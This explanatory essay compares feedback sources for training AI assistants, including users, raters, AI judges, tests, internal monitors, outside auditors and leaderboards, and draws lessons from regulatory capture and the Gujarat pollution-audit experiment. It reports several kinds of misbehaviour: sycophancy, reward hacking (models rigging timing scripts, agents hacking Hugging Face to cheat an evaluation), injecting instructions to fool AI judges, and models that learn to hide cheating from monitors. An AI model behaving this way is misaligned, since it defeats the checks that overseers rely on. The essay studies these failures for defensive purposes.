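*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a still shorter delay. Its method shows the model the user's next message, such as a complaint that it ignored an instruction, and checks which words of the original answer become less likely. Training then discourages those words. This hindsight covers only the conversation, not what happens after the user acts on the answer, so a user whom the assistant has misled would see no reason to complain.

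No major AI company appears to have reported training a general assistant on how its advice turned out weeks later. One likely reason is that companies can update their models faster than those outcomes become known. Cursor takes about five hours to collect data, train a model and test it, so it could repeat this cycle roughly 100 times before a three-week follow-up arrived, and the follow-up would be about a model that users no longer had. Cursor tries to train each model on data from that same model, because data from earlier models make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimization.

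Delayed outcomes seem more practical for checking an assistant than for training it continuously. A developer could follow up on a random sample of conversations, along with a comparison group, and see whether the versions of the assistant that earned the best immediate ratings also led to the best results. This would require far fewer answers than training does, but millions of people might already have acted on the assistant's advice by the time the results came in.

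## Which feedback sources are hardest to influence?

Developers can check an assistant's advice against what happens later, but those outcomes arrive too late to be the only check. Developers can also ask experts, run automatic tests, use other AI models as judges or examine the system's internal workings. Some of these sources are hard for a system to influence, but several of the hardest to influence measure very little of what people want.

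### Five tests for a source

Five questions help to predict how well a source will hold up.

1. How much contact does it have with the system? Someone who talks with an assistant every day gives it many chances to please or persuade them, while a program that checks a sum gives it none.
2. Can it see what the system did? A traveller who sees only the chat can't tell that a booking failed, but someone with the booking record can.
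3. Does it depend on the system or its maker? Some users rely on an assistant for company, and paid raters rely on its developer for work.
4. How much repeated optimization does it face? A judge that catches most bad answers today may miss most of those that remain after long training against it.
5. How close is its verdict to what people value? A program can pass every test and still be no use to the person who asked for it.

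The table rates eight sources on these questions, based on how developers typically use each source. A source is harder to influence if contact, dependence and optimization are low, and more useful if visibility and closeness are high. Internal monitors are detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers, such as those in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The outside public means people who don't use the system and have no stake in it. The ratings are rough and could change if a source were used differently.

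| Source | Contact | Visibility | Dependence | Optimization | Closeness | A relevant finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | High | Low | Varies | High | High | Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies up to 15% higher |
| Paid raters | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium | In a test by Wen and colleagues, training raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65% |
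| Experts | Medium | Medium | Varies | Low | Medium | Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, although users liked it |
| AI judges | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | An AI judge often missed the subtler manipulation in the experiments by Williams and colleagues |
| Checkable outcomes | None | High | Low | High | Low | Farquhar and colleagues saw a model learn to write trivial tests that poor code could pass |
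| Randomized comparison groups | One group only | Effects only | High | Medium | Varies | A comparison group showed Luettgau and colleagues that advice people valued had not improved their well-being |
| Internal monitors | None | Medium | High | Low so far | Low | Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies cheating |
| Outside public | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | AI models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters whom readers had blamed, according to Cheng and colleagues |

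The outside public does well on every question except visibility, but that exception is serious because people who never use an assistant can't object to private conversations they never see.

### How developers targeted a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, rates models by public vote. Anyone can type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. The votes seem independent of developers, because most voters don't work for them and can't see which company made each model. But a high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a strong reason to optimize for it.

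In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena's rankings that differed from the one it released to the public. LMArena later said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The customized model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena ranked the public version 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

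According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", and the site did not specifically forbid customized versions. A Meta vice-president denied that the company had trained on benchmark tests. Even if Meta broke no rule, the gap between the two versions suggests that a developer can gain many places on the leaderboard by tuning a model to voters' tastes.

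In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. They found that the site let some developers privately test many variants and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which developers can use for training. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

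Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, because the top score is partly luck. If 27 equally good variants each had a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest would be about 10 points too high on average. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. By its own analysis, the inflation is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The inflation also shrinks towards zero as new people vote.

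Arena is right that fresh votes remove luck, but they don't remove real differences in how much the variants please voters. If the 27 variants were equally accurate and some flattered people more, the developer would tend to pick a flattering one, and later voters would confirm its score. Arena says that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, but that follows only if pleasing voters and being a better model are the same thing. The Llama 4 episode is evidence that they can differ.

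The site has repaired part of the problem. Its default ranking has corrected for style since May 2025, and *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a similar correction. For each vote, it compares the two answers on length and on their numbers of headings, list items and bold phrases. The difference in length, for example, is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so an answer of 600 tokens scores 0.5 against one of 200. A statistical model estimates how much such differences affect votes and takes that effect out of the ratings.

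People noticed a bias and the site adjusted its score, which is roughly how supporters of continual correction hope it will work. But the adjustment may also take away credit for useful detail, and it can't remove a bias that nobody measures. Counting headings, for example, won't reveal flattery or false confidence. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that votes like these favour answers that seem helpful, and do much less to enforce accuracy, honesty and safety. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that evaluations based on preferences are still vulnerable to manipulation.

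### Experts, comparison groups and outsiders

Experts have an advantage over leaderboard voters because they know what to look for, which may be why some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o that the A/B test missed. There are also too few experts to rate all the answers that training needs, so models are optimized less for their approval than for that of users and raters. This gives experts some protection from being influenced, but training a reward model to imitate them removes it.

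Knowledge gives only limited protection against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters and other skilled human persuaders. AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. These figures don't measure how far AI would shift an expert's views, but they give little reason to think that knowing a subject makes someone immune. The researchers also warn that misaligned AI systems could try to persuade the people who audit them.

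Randomized comparison groups can separate a system's effects from differences in who chooses to use it, but they don't make the measured outcome any harder to influence. The A/B test of GPT-4o was randomized, but OpenAI later concluded that the test lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail. The number of people who got a refund they were owed would be much harder to influence than thumbs-up ratings.

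People outside the system can recognize behaviour that its users have come to accept, as the mockery of GPT-4o showed. But this group is shrinking. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Even someone who has never used ChatGPT may have read many AI-written arguments. Records of what people thought before much contact with AI could provide a fixed baseline, though they would gradually go out of date.

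### AI judges as targets

AI judges are attractive because they are cheap, don't grow attached to an assistant, and can read records that users don't see, such as a booking log. However, a system can still influence a judge through the answers the judge reads.

One way to attack a judge is to include instructions in the answer telling the judge to award full marks. Another is to imitate features the judge associates with good work, such as a confident summary, neat headings or a claim to have checked every figure. Training can teach a model the second method without anyone intending it. Developers can tell the judge to ignore instructions in the answer, hide which model wrote it and give the judge a correct solution for comparison, but each of these measures blocks only some attacks.

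Ordinary persuasion may work on AI judges too, since models gave in more often than people did in the payment test described earlier. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, heavy optimization against a fixed AI judge made the assistant worse by the standard the judge had learned to imitate.

Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena correctly objects that this result doesn't measure performance on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions scored by an AI judge, with no human votes. The result is hard to interpret because the model may have become better at answering this kind of question, or it may have learned to write answers that the AI judge scores highly. To find out which, the team could ask experts who have the correct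 solutions to grade the same answers.

If the same company trains the judge and the assistant on similar data, the two models may also make the same mistakes. An assistant that has learned a false claim about a medicine could then get the top score for repeating it, without any attempt at manipulation.

### What tests and proofs leave out

A checkable outcome is a fact that a program or a simple measurement can settle, such as whether a proof is valid or a payment arrived. An AI system can't change the result by being charming. When this kind of feedback fails, it is usually because people chose the wrong thing to check.

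A developer might ask for a program that sorts a list and test only that the output is in ascending order. A program that deletes the whole list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. A mathematical proof that this program meets the requirement would be valid, but the program would still be useless. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Writing down everything that matters is easy for a short sorting program but much harder for a company's payroll system.

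Models often find such gaps. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training openly available models with reinforcement learning and reports consistent reward hacking across a range of models and settings. *Why do models task game* reports experiments mainly with DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one task, the model has to make a dashboard's charts appear in less than 150 milliseconds, as measured by a script. The model could pass by speeding up the charts or by changing what the script measures.

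A system that can reach the test is even more dangerous. According to Goodfire, in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents working together hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. A test is hard to influence only if the system can't get at its answers, its code or the computer that runs it.

### What happens when developers train against a monitor

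Internal monitors don't read a model's answers, so the model can't influence them by writing persuasively. These monitors can still lose their value if developers use them in training.

Suppose a model cheats on 20 of every 100 tasks and a monitor catches 16 of those cases. A developer who knows that the monitor catches 80% of cheating can work out the true rate. The developer then penalizes every case the monitor catches. In half of those 16 cases, the model learns to do the task honestly, and in the other half it learns to cheat in a way the monitor misses. The model now cheats on 12 of every 100 tasks, and the monitor catches none of these cases. The training has reduced cheating by 40%, but the developer may think the problem is solved.

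This problem has already occurred with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *AI safety at the frontier* (2025), a research roundup, summarizes a finding that optimizing directly against such monitors led models to obscure their reasoning instead of behaving better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, which made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts but no less likely to take them.

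Leaving a model's reasoning out of the score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. When the open-model project added the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

Detectors that read internal activity may be harder to fool, and Goodfire's can look for cheating in real time. But the probe used by Wen and colleagues did little better than chance on a model trained with ordinary RLHF. The results may differ because the two teams were looking for different things. When a model exploits a faulty test, its internal activity may show this, but a model that has learned to write convincing mistakes may have no internal sign that separates them from correct answers. If so, internal monitors will be better at catching deliberate cheating than flattery.

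Anthropic uses such monitors on its deployed models but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, as Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Researchers don't understand the limits of many monitoring techniques well, and some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). In a discussion below *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader says that researchers who plan for misaligned models usually assume monitors like these will fail, and rely mainly on making some actions impossible for the model.

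### The trade-off between coverage and resistance

Proofs and test results are hard to flatter, but they cover little of what people want from an assistant. Human judgment can take in tact, clarity and whether advice suits the person who asked for it, and it is easier to sway. In the earlier calculation, where flattery raised ratings by g and lowered an answer's real worth by h, a check had to make up more than g/(g + h) of the score. That assumed the check measured the whole loss. If it measures only a share c of the loss, its weight w has to satisfy

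w > g / (g + ch).

With the earlier figures of g = 0.1 and h = 0.2, a check that covers the whole loss must make up more than one third of the score. If it covers only a quarter of the loss, it must make up more than two thirds, and if it covers none, it can't help at any weight.

When a narrow check determines most of the score, training does little to improve anything the check doesn't cover. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model's programs became harder to read as it learned to pass the tests. A developer who relies on tests to prevent flattery may get an assistant that is accurate but unpleasant to use, or one that answers only the part of a question that a program can grade.

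Developers can ease the trade-off by making more of each answer checkable. A reply about a cancelled flight may contain a date, a legal rule and advice about whether to complain. A program can verify the date, and a lawyer can verify the rule. Users would then judge the advice after seeing both results, so a long list of false claims would be less likely to impress them. This takes more work than asking for a thumbs-up, and it helps least with personal questions, where almost everything depends on judgment.

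### Combining sources that make different mistakes

If three feedback sources each miss 20% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of bad answers get past all three. But if all three miss the same answers, using them together is no better than using one.

Even a small overlap in what feedback sources miss can remove about half of the benefit of combining them. Suppose three sources each miss 20% of bad answers. Half of these misses are answers that fool every source, perhaps because they cite a convincing invented statistic, and the other half are independent mistakes. About 10.1% of bad answers then get past all three sources, and adding more sources of the same kind can't bring the figure below 10%.

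Users, paid raters and AI judges all read the answer, so the same misleading statistic could fool them all. A user's rating and a booking record are much more likely to fail for different reasons. Developers could measure how far the sources' mistakes overlap by planting known faults in a sample of answers and noting which sources miss each one.

How developers combine the sources also matters. If they average the scores, a system can make up for a worse expert review by pleasing users more. Holding back any answer or model that even one source rejects prevents this, but it causes more false alarms. If each of three independent sources wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, together they reject about 14%. One compromise is to investigate when sources disagree, especially when the score that is easiest to influence rises and the others don't.

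Training can undo the benefit of combining sources. If a system could write 1,000 different bad answers to a question, about eight would get past all three independent checks. If those eight score higher than an honest answer, the system will tend to learn to produce them given enough training. The 0.8% figure applies to bad answers that a system produces by chance, so it is too low once the system has trained against all three sources.

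### Keeping some sources out of training

The best protection against this is to keep at least one good feedback source out of training and use it only to check the result. That source should also differ in kind from those in the training score, because a second set of thumbs-up ratings would share the bias of the first even if the developer kept it out of training.

A feedback source can face optimization even if no training algorithm uses it. Developers who use a hidden test to choose the best of 27 variants are selecting on that test, though only weakly. Their choice can carry at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8, bits of information from the test, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Training on 100,000 comparisons between two answers can carry up to 100,000 bits. A hidden test used once per launch should therefore stay informative for much longer than one used in training, but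 each use still makes it slightly less informative.

A test's reliability falls faster if engineers see detailed results and keep adjusting the model until it passes. The passing model may be fixed, or it may have faults the test misses. A developer can slow this by releasing only a pass or fail, limiting how often each team can run the test, and replacing questions after use. When a reserved monitor catches cheating, engineers can also look for the faulty task that rewarded it and repair the task, instead of penalizing whatever the monitor flags. The repair still lets some information from the monitor influence training, but it removes a reason to cheat, whereas penalizing flagged behavior rewards cheating that the monitor can't see.

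If developers reserve a feedback source for testing, they can't train on some of their best evidence. When expert judgments are expensive to collect, a company might reasonably train on most of them and hold back a random tenth. It could use that tenth to check whether the model had memorized the rated examples, but not whether it had learned to fool the experts. For that, it would need another kind of evidence, such as what happened to people who followed the model's advice.

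Outside organizations can hold the reserved tests, so that developers can't train on them or quietly drop a bad result. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who keep part of their process private. If only the evaluator can see the questions, nobody else can find mistakes in them or check that every developer was treated the same. A second organization could inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. For public leaderboards, Singh and colleagues also recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants. That would have let people see how Meta's other 26 variants did.

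## What do captured regulators and paid auditors teach?

A developer can also influence the outside organization that judges it with a secret test, by paying the organization, hiring its staff or deciding what it sees. Governments had this problem long before AI. *Regulatory capture* happens when an agency meant to control an industry for the public's benefit comes to serve the industry instead.

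### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*), but people now associate the idea with his article.

His explanation depends on who has enough at stake to follow an issue. By his figures, US limits on oil imports cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Spread over about 205 million Americans, that was roughly $24 each, too little to make most people study oil policy or change their vote. The oil industry gained enough from the limits to justify campaigning for them. A politician who refused such favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone who would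 grant them, and few voters would notice the refusal.

Stigler's evidence includes load limits from the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains. A wish to protect the roads can't explain that difference.

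Other evidence is weaker. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members, and so more votes, or if its members were concentrated in cities, where they could organize more easily. He tested both predictions for 11 occupations, and only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant. All nine were in the expected direction, but he conceded that the results were not robust.

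Industries can influence regulators through money and careers. Stigler noted that a company can reward a legislator who is a lawyer by hiring the legislator's law firm. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later research, including models of "revolving doors", in which officials move between an agency and the industry it regulates. An official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on a company without taking a bribe. The review also covers how companies can threaten officials.

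Regulators also depend on the industry for information. A company usually knows more about its own costs and risks than the agency does, and it can choose which facts to present. Even an honest official can then make the decision the company wants, and higher pay would not prevent this.

Regulators and auditors may come to see problems as the industry does. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

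Capture is easier to allege than to prove, because an agency that agrees with an industry may just have heard a good argument. A retrospective in ProMarket says that Stigler overclaimed when he described industry control as the rule. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a book on preventing capture, argue that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses. They say capture varies in degree and form, and they treat its prevention as something researchers can study. To study it well, researchers need to know what an honest judge would have reported, which Duflo and colleagues found a way to measure.

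### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and take air and water samples. The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the state could decertify auditors for false reports.

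Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, and its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

Duflo and colleagues designed a different system together with the regulator, which was closely involved from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

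1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. These *back-checks* were unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the audit.
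4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the team also ran back-checks at factories under the old rules to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
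|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just within the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks did, probably because making up an unremarkable number was cheaper than measuring. As a result, the regulator couldn't tell which factories were over the limit or which were clean.

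Some firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the rules didn't work by attracting more honest auditors. The result suggests that incentives can overcome an auditor's sympathy for clients, although random assignment also separated auditors from the clients they knew best.

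#### Did more honest audits reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers have good evidence that those readings were real.

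The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. This matches how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behavior only where a bad report was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

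The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked them, and back-checks alone would leave auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Accuracy pay probably helped by itself, because the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when it began, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing.

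They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. The system ran for only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Credit ratings and the cost of honesty

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Suppose an agency earns $500,000 for each rating, and a bank plans to issue ten more bonds. An honest low rating that drove away half of that business would cost the agency $2.5 million.

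Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one step on the rating scale, and the issuer publishes only the highest rating. The published rating will be about 0.85 steps too high on average. Developers inflate their scores in the same way when they test many variants on a leaderboard and publish only the best result.

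The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating by the rating agency Moody's in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure doesn't show why the ratings failed, because honest analysts who didn't expect house prices to fall nationwide would have made many of the same mistakes.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one rating agency that both assessed CDOs, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid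 agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Governments have responded to such conflicts mainly with oversight and disclosure. In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. After Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law placed company auditors under a new oversight body. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge upfront.

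These reforms still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no audit market that worked differently.

### How far the comparison with AI training holds

A factory that can dismiss its auditor and an assistant trained on user ratings both influence the rewards and information their judges receive. The main routes of regulatory capture resemble the three kinds of influence on feedback. Career rewards for regulators work like pleasing a rater, selective disclosure works like hiding a failed booking, and a shared outlook works like a shift in the rater's preferences. Gujarat's factories knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, much as a model that recognizes a test can behave better during it.

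The remedies are similar as well. Random assignment and a fixed fee kept a factory from affecting who audited it or what the auditor earned, and decoupled feedback is meant to limit an AI system's influence over its feedback in training in a similar way. Stigler had already drawn this lesson by 1971, when he wrote that it was useless to preach to the commissioners who regulated the railways and that reformers should reward them on a basis unrelated to their services to the railways.

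However, companies act deliberately, whereas a model can learn to influence feedback without any plan, so rare checks are more useful against companies than against models. Suppose a false report is worth 10,000 rupees to an auditor and has a 20% chance of being back-checked. An auditor who thinks ahead will be honest if the penalty is more than 50,000 rupees, even if no back-check has happened yet. A simple learning system has to experience the penalty, probably many times, before its behaviour changes.

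Companies take years to influence their regulators by building a lobbying operation or hiring away an agency's staff, which gives journalists, courts and rivals time to notice. A developer can retrain a model within hours, so the model could find a weakness in its feedback long before any outside review.

The law can punish companies in ways that it can't punish models. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and auditors could lose their certificates. For a model, a penalty is only part of the training score, and the model may learn to avoid it by hiding its behaviour better. Laws can still punish the developer, so the lessons from regulators and auditors apply most directly to the outside organizations that check AI companies.

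### Who chooses and pays AI auditors in 2026?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed an AI safety accord. It has fewer than 400 words and four main points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Each company is to set up internal safety controls and work with an external auditor. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) reports that the auditor is to assess whether the controls work as intended and report to a committee of independent board members.

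The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and it includes a statement that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The computer scientist Robin Jia, quoted in the same article, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

In early December the White House added deadlines. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would set up its own safety team and hire an outside auditor to monitor its models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model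 safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

In its basic structure, this resembles the system that failed in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the judge | Who pays | Who checks the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central pool | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings |
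| Typical credit rating | The issuer | The issuer | Investors, once debts start to go bad |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody, in the published commitments |

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and could profit from stricter rules, but her question is a good one.

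Many auditors in Gujarat made up results, but the new auditors won't necessarily do the same. Much of the public is watching these six companies, and well-known evaluators have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in markets with few firms, but say recent US history suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

#### Access and publication

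AI auditors also depend on developers for access. Gujarat's auditors could take water samples themselves, but an AI auditor may need internal models, training records and staff interviews that only the developer can provide. A developer can therefore weaken an audit by showing the auditor less, without paying for a favourable conclusion.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are credible and is glad that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily. But he says they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the arrangement meets its commitments under the accord. Both claims could be true, because the accord requires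 less than Altman promised.

Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation into negotiations between the two companies and outside evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

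Companies have legitimate secrets, and a report that explained how to misuse a model could do harm. But letting a company approve the whole report goes much further than letting it remove those details. Even under Gujarat's old rules, auditors sent their reports to both the factory and the regulator. AI auditors could similarly give a full copy to a government body, and a third party could settle disputes about what to remove from the public version.

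#### Shared outlook among evaluators

Evaluators who take no money from developers can still be biased. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Such ties could make an evaluator too suspicious of developers, or too trusting of those whose staff share its views, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong. A practical response is to have evaluators with different backgrounds repeat some of each other's tests, as the back-checkers did.

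### Annual audits in Illinois and other proposals

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the law requires the audits, developers can't quietly drop them when they become inconvenient. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, under an order from the state's High Court. Whether Illinois gets more reliable reports than Gujarat did will depend largely on how freely developers can choose and replace their auditors, and on whether anyone repeats part of the auditors' work to check it.

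Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organization modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing setting up a body of their own to test advanced models before release.

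An organization like this could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, so that no single developer could reward a lenient auditor. But developers could still influence the organization by acting together. Stigler predicted that industries would use regulation to keep out competitors. His example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start between its creation in 1938 and his article in 1971. A standards body run by the largest AI companies could similarly require tests that smaller rivals can't afford. Government oversight and a board with a majority of outsiders would reduce this risk, though the companies can influence officials too.

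Tech Policy Press points out that charitable donations have paid for some independent assessments of AI but are unpredictable. A compulsory levy on large developers would be steadier, as long as a company couldn't reduce its payments after a critical report.

The Gujarat design would need changes to work for AI. Learning how a developer trains and monitors its models takes time, so auditors who are replaced every year might never understand the company well. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings. There are also few qualified evaluators, and many already have contracts with the companies they would audit, so assigning them at random might not offer much independence at first.

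Back-checks could be easier for AI models than for factories in one respect, because a second team can run the same tests on an identical saved copy of a model, while the water leaving a factory changes from day to day. An oversight body could also plant a known fault in a copy and see whether the auditor reports it. Rahman (2012), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, proposed a theoretical version of this check, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor notices.

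Honest reports would still need consequences. Under the accord, a developer that fails its audit faces embarrassment and perhaps pressure from its board, while Gujarat's dirtiest factories faced closure. If the evidence from Gujarat carries over, the public might learn more about AI systems from better audits, but without penalties developers might not change those systems much.

Auditors also need a reliable way to measure AI systems. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that these systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A laboratory can settle a disagreement about a water sample, but if two honest auditors disagreed about whether an assistant manipulates its users, repeating the audit would not show who was right.
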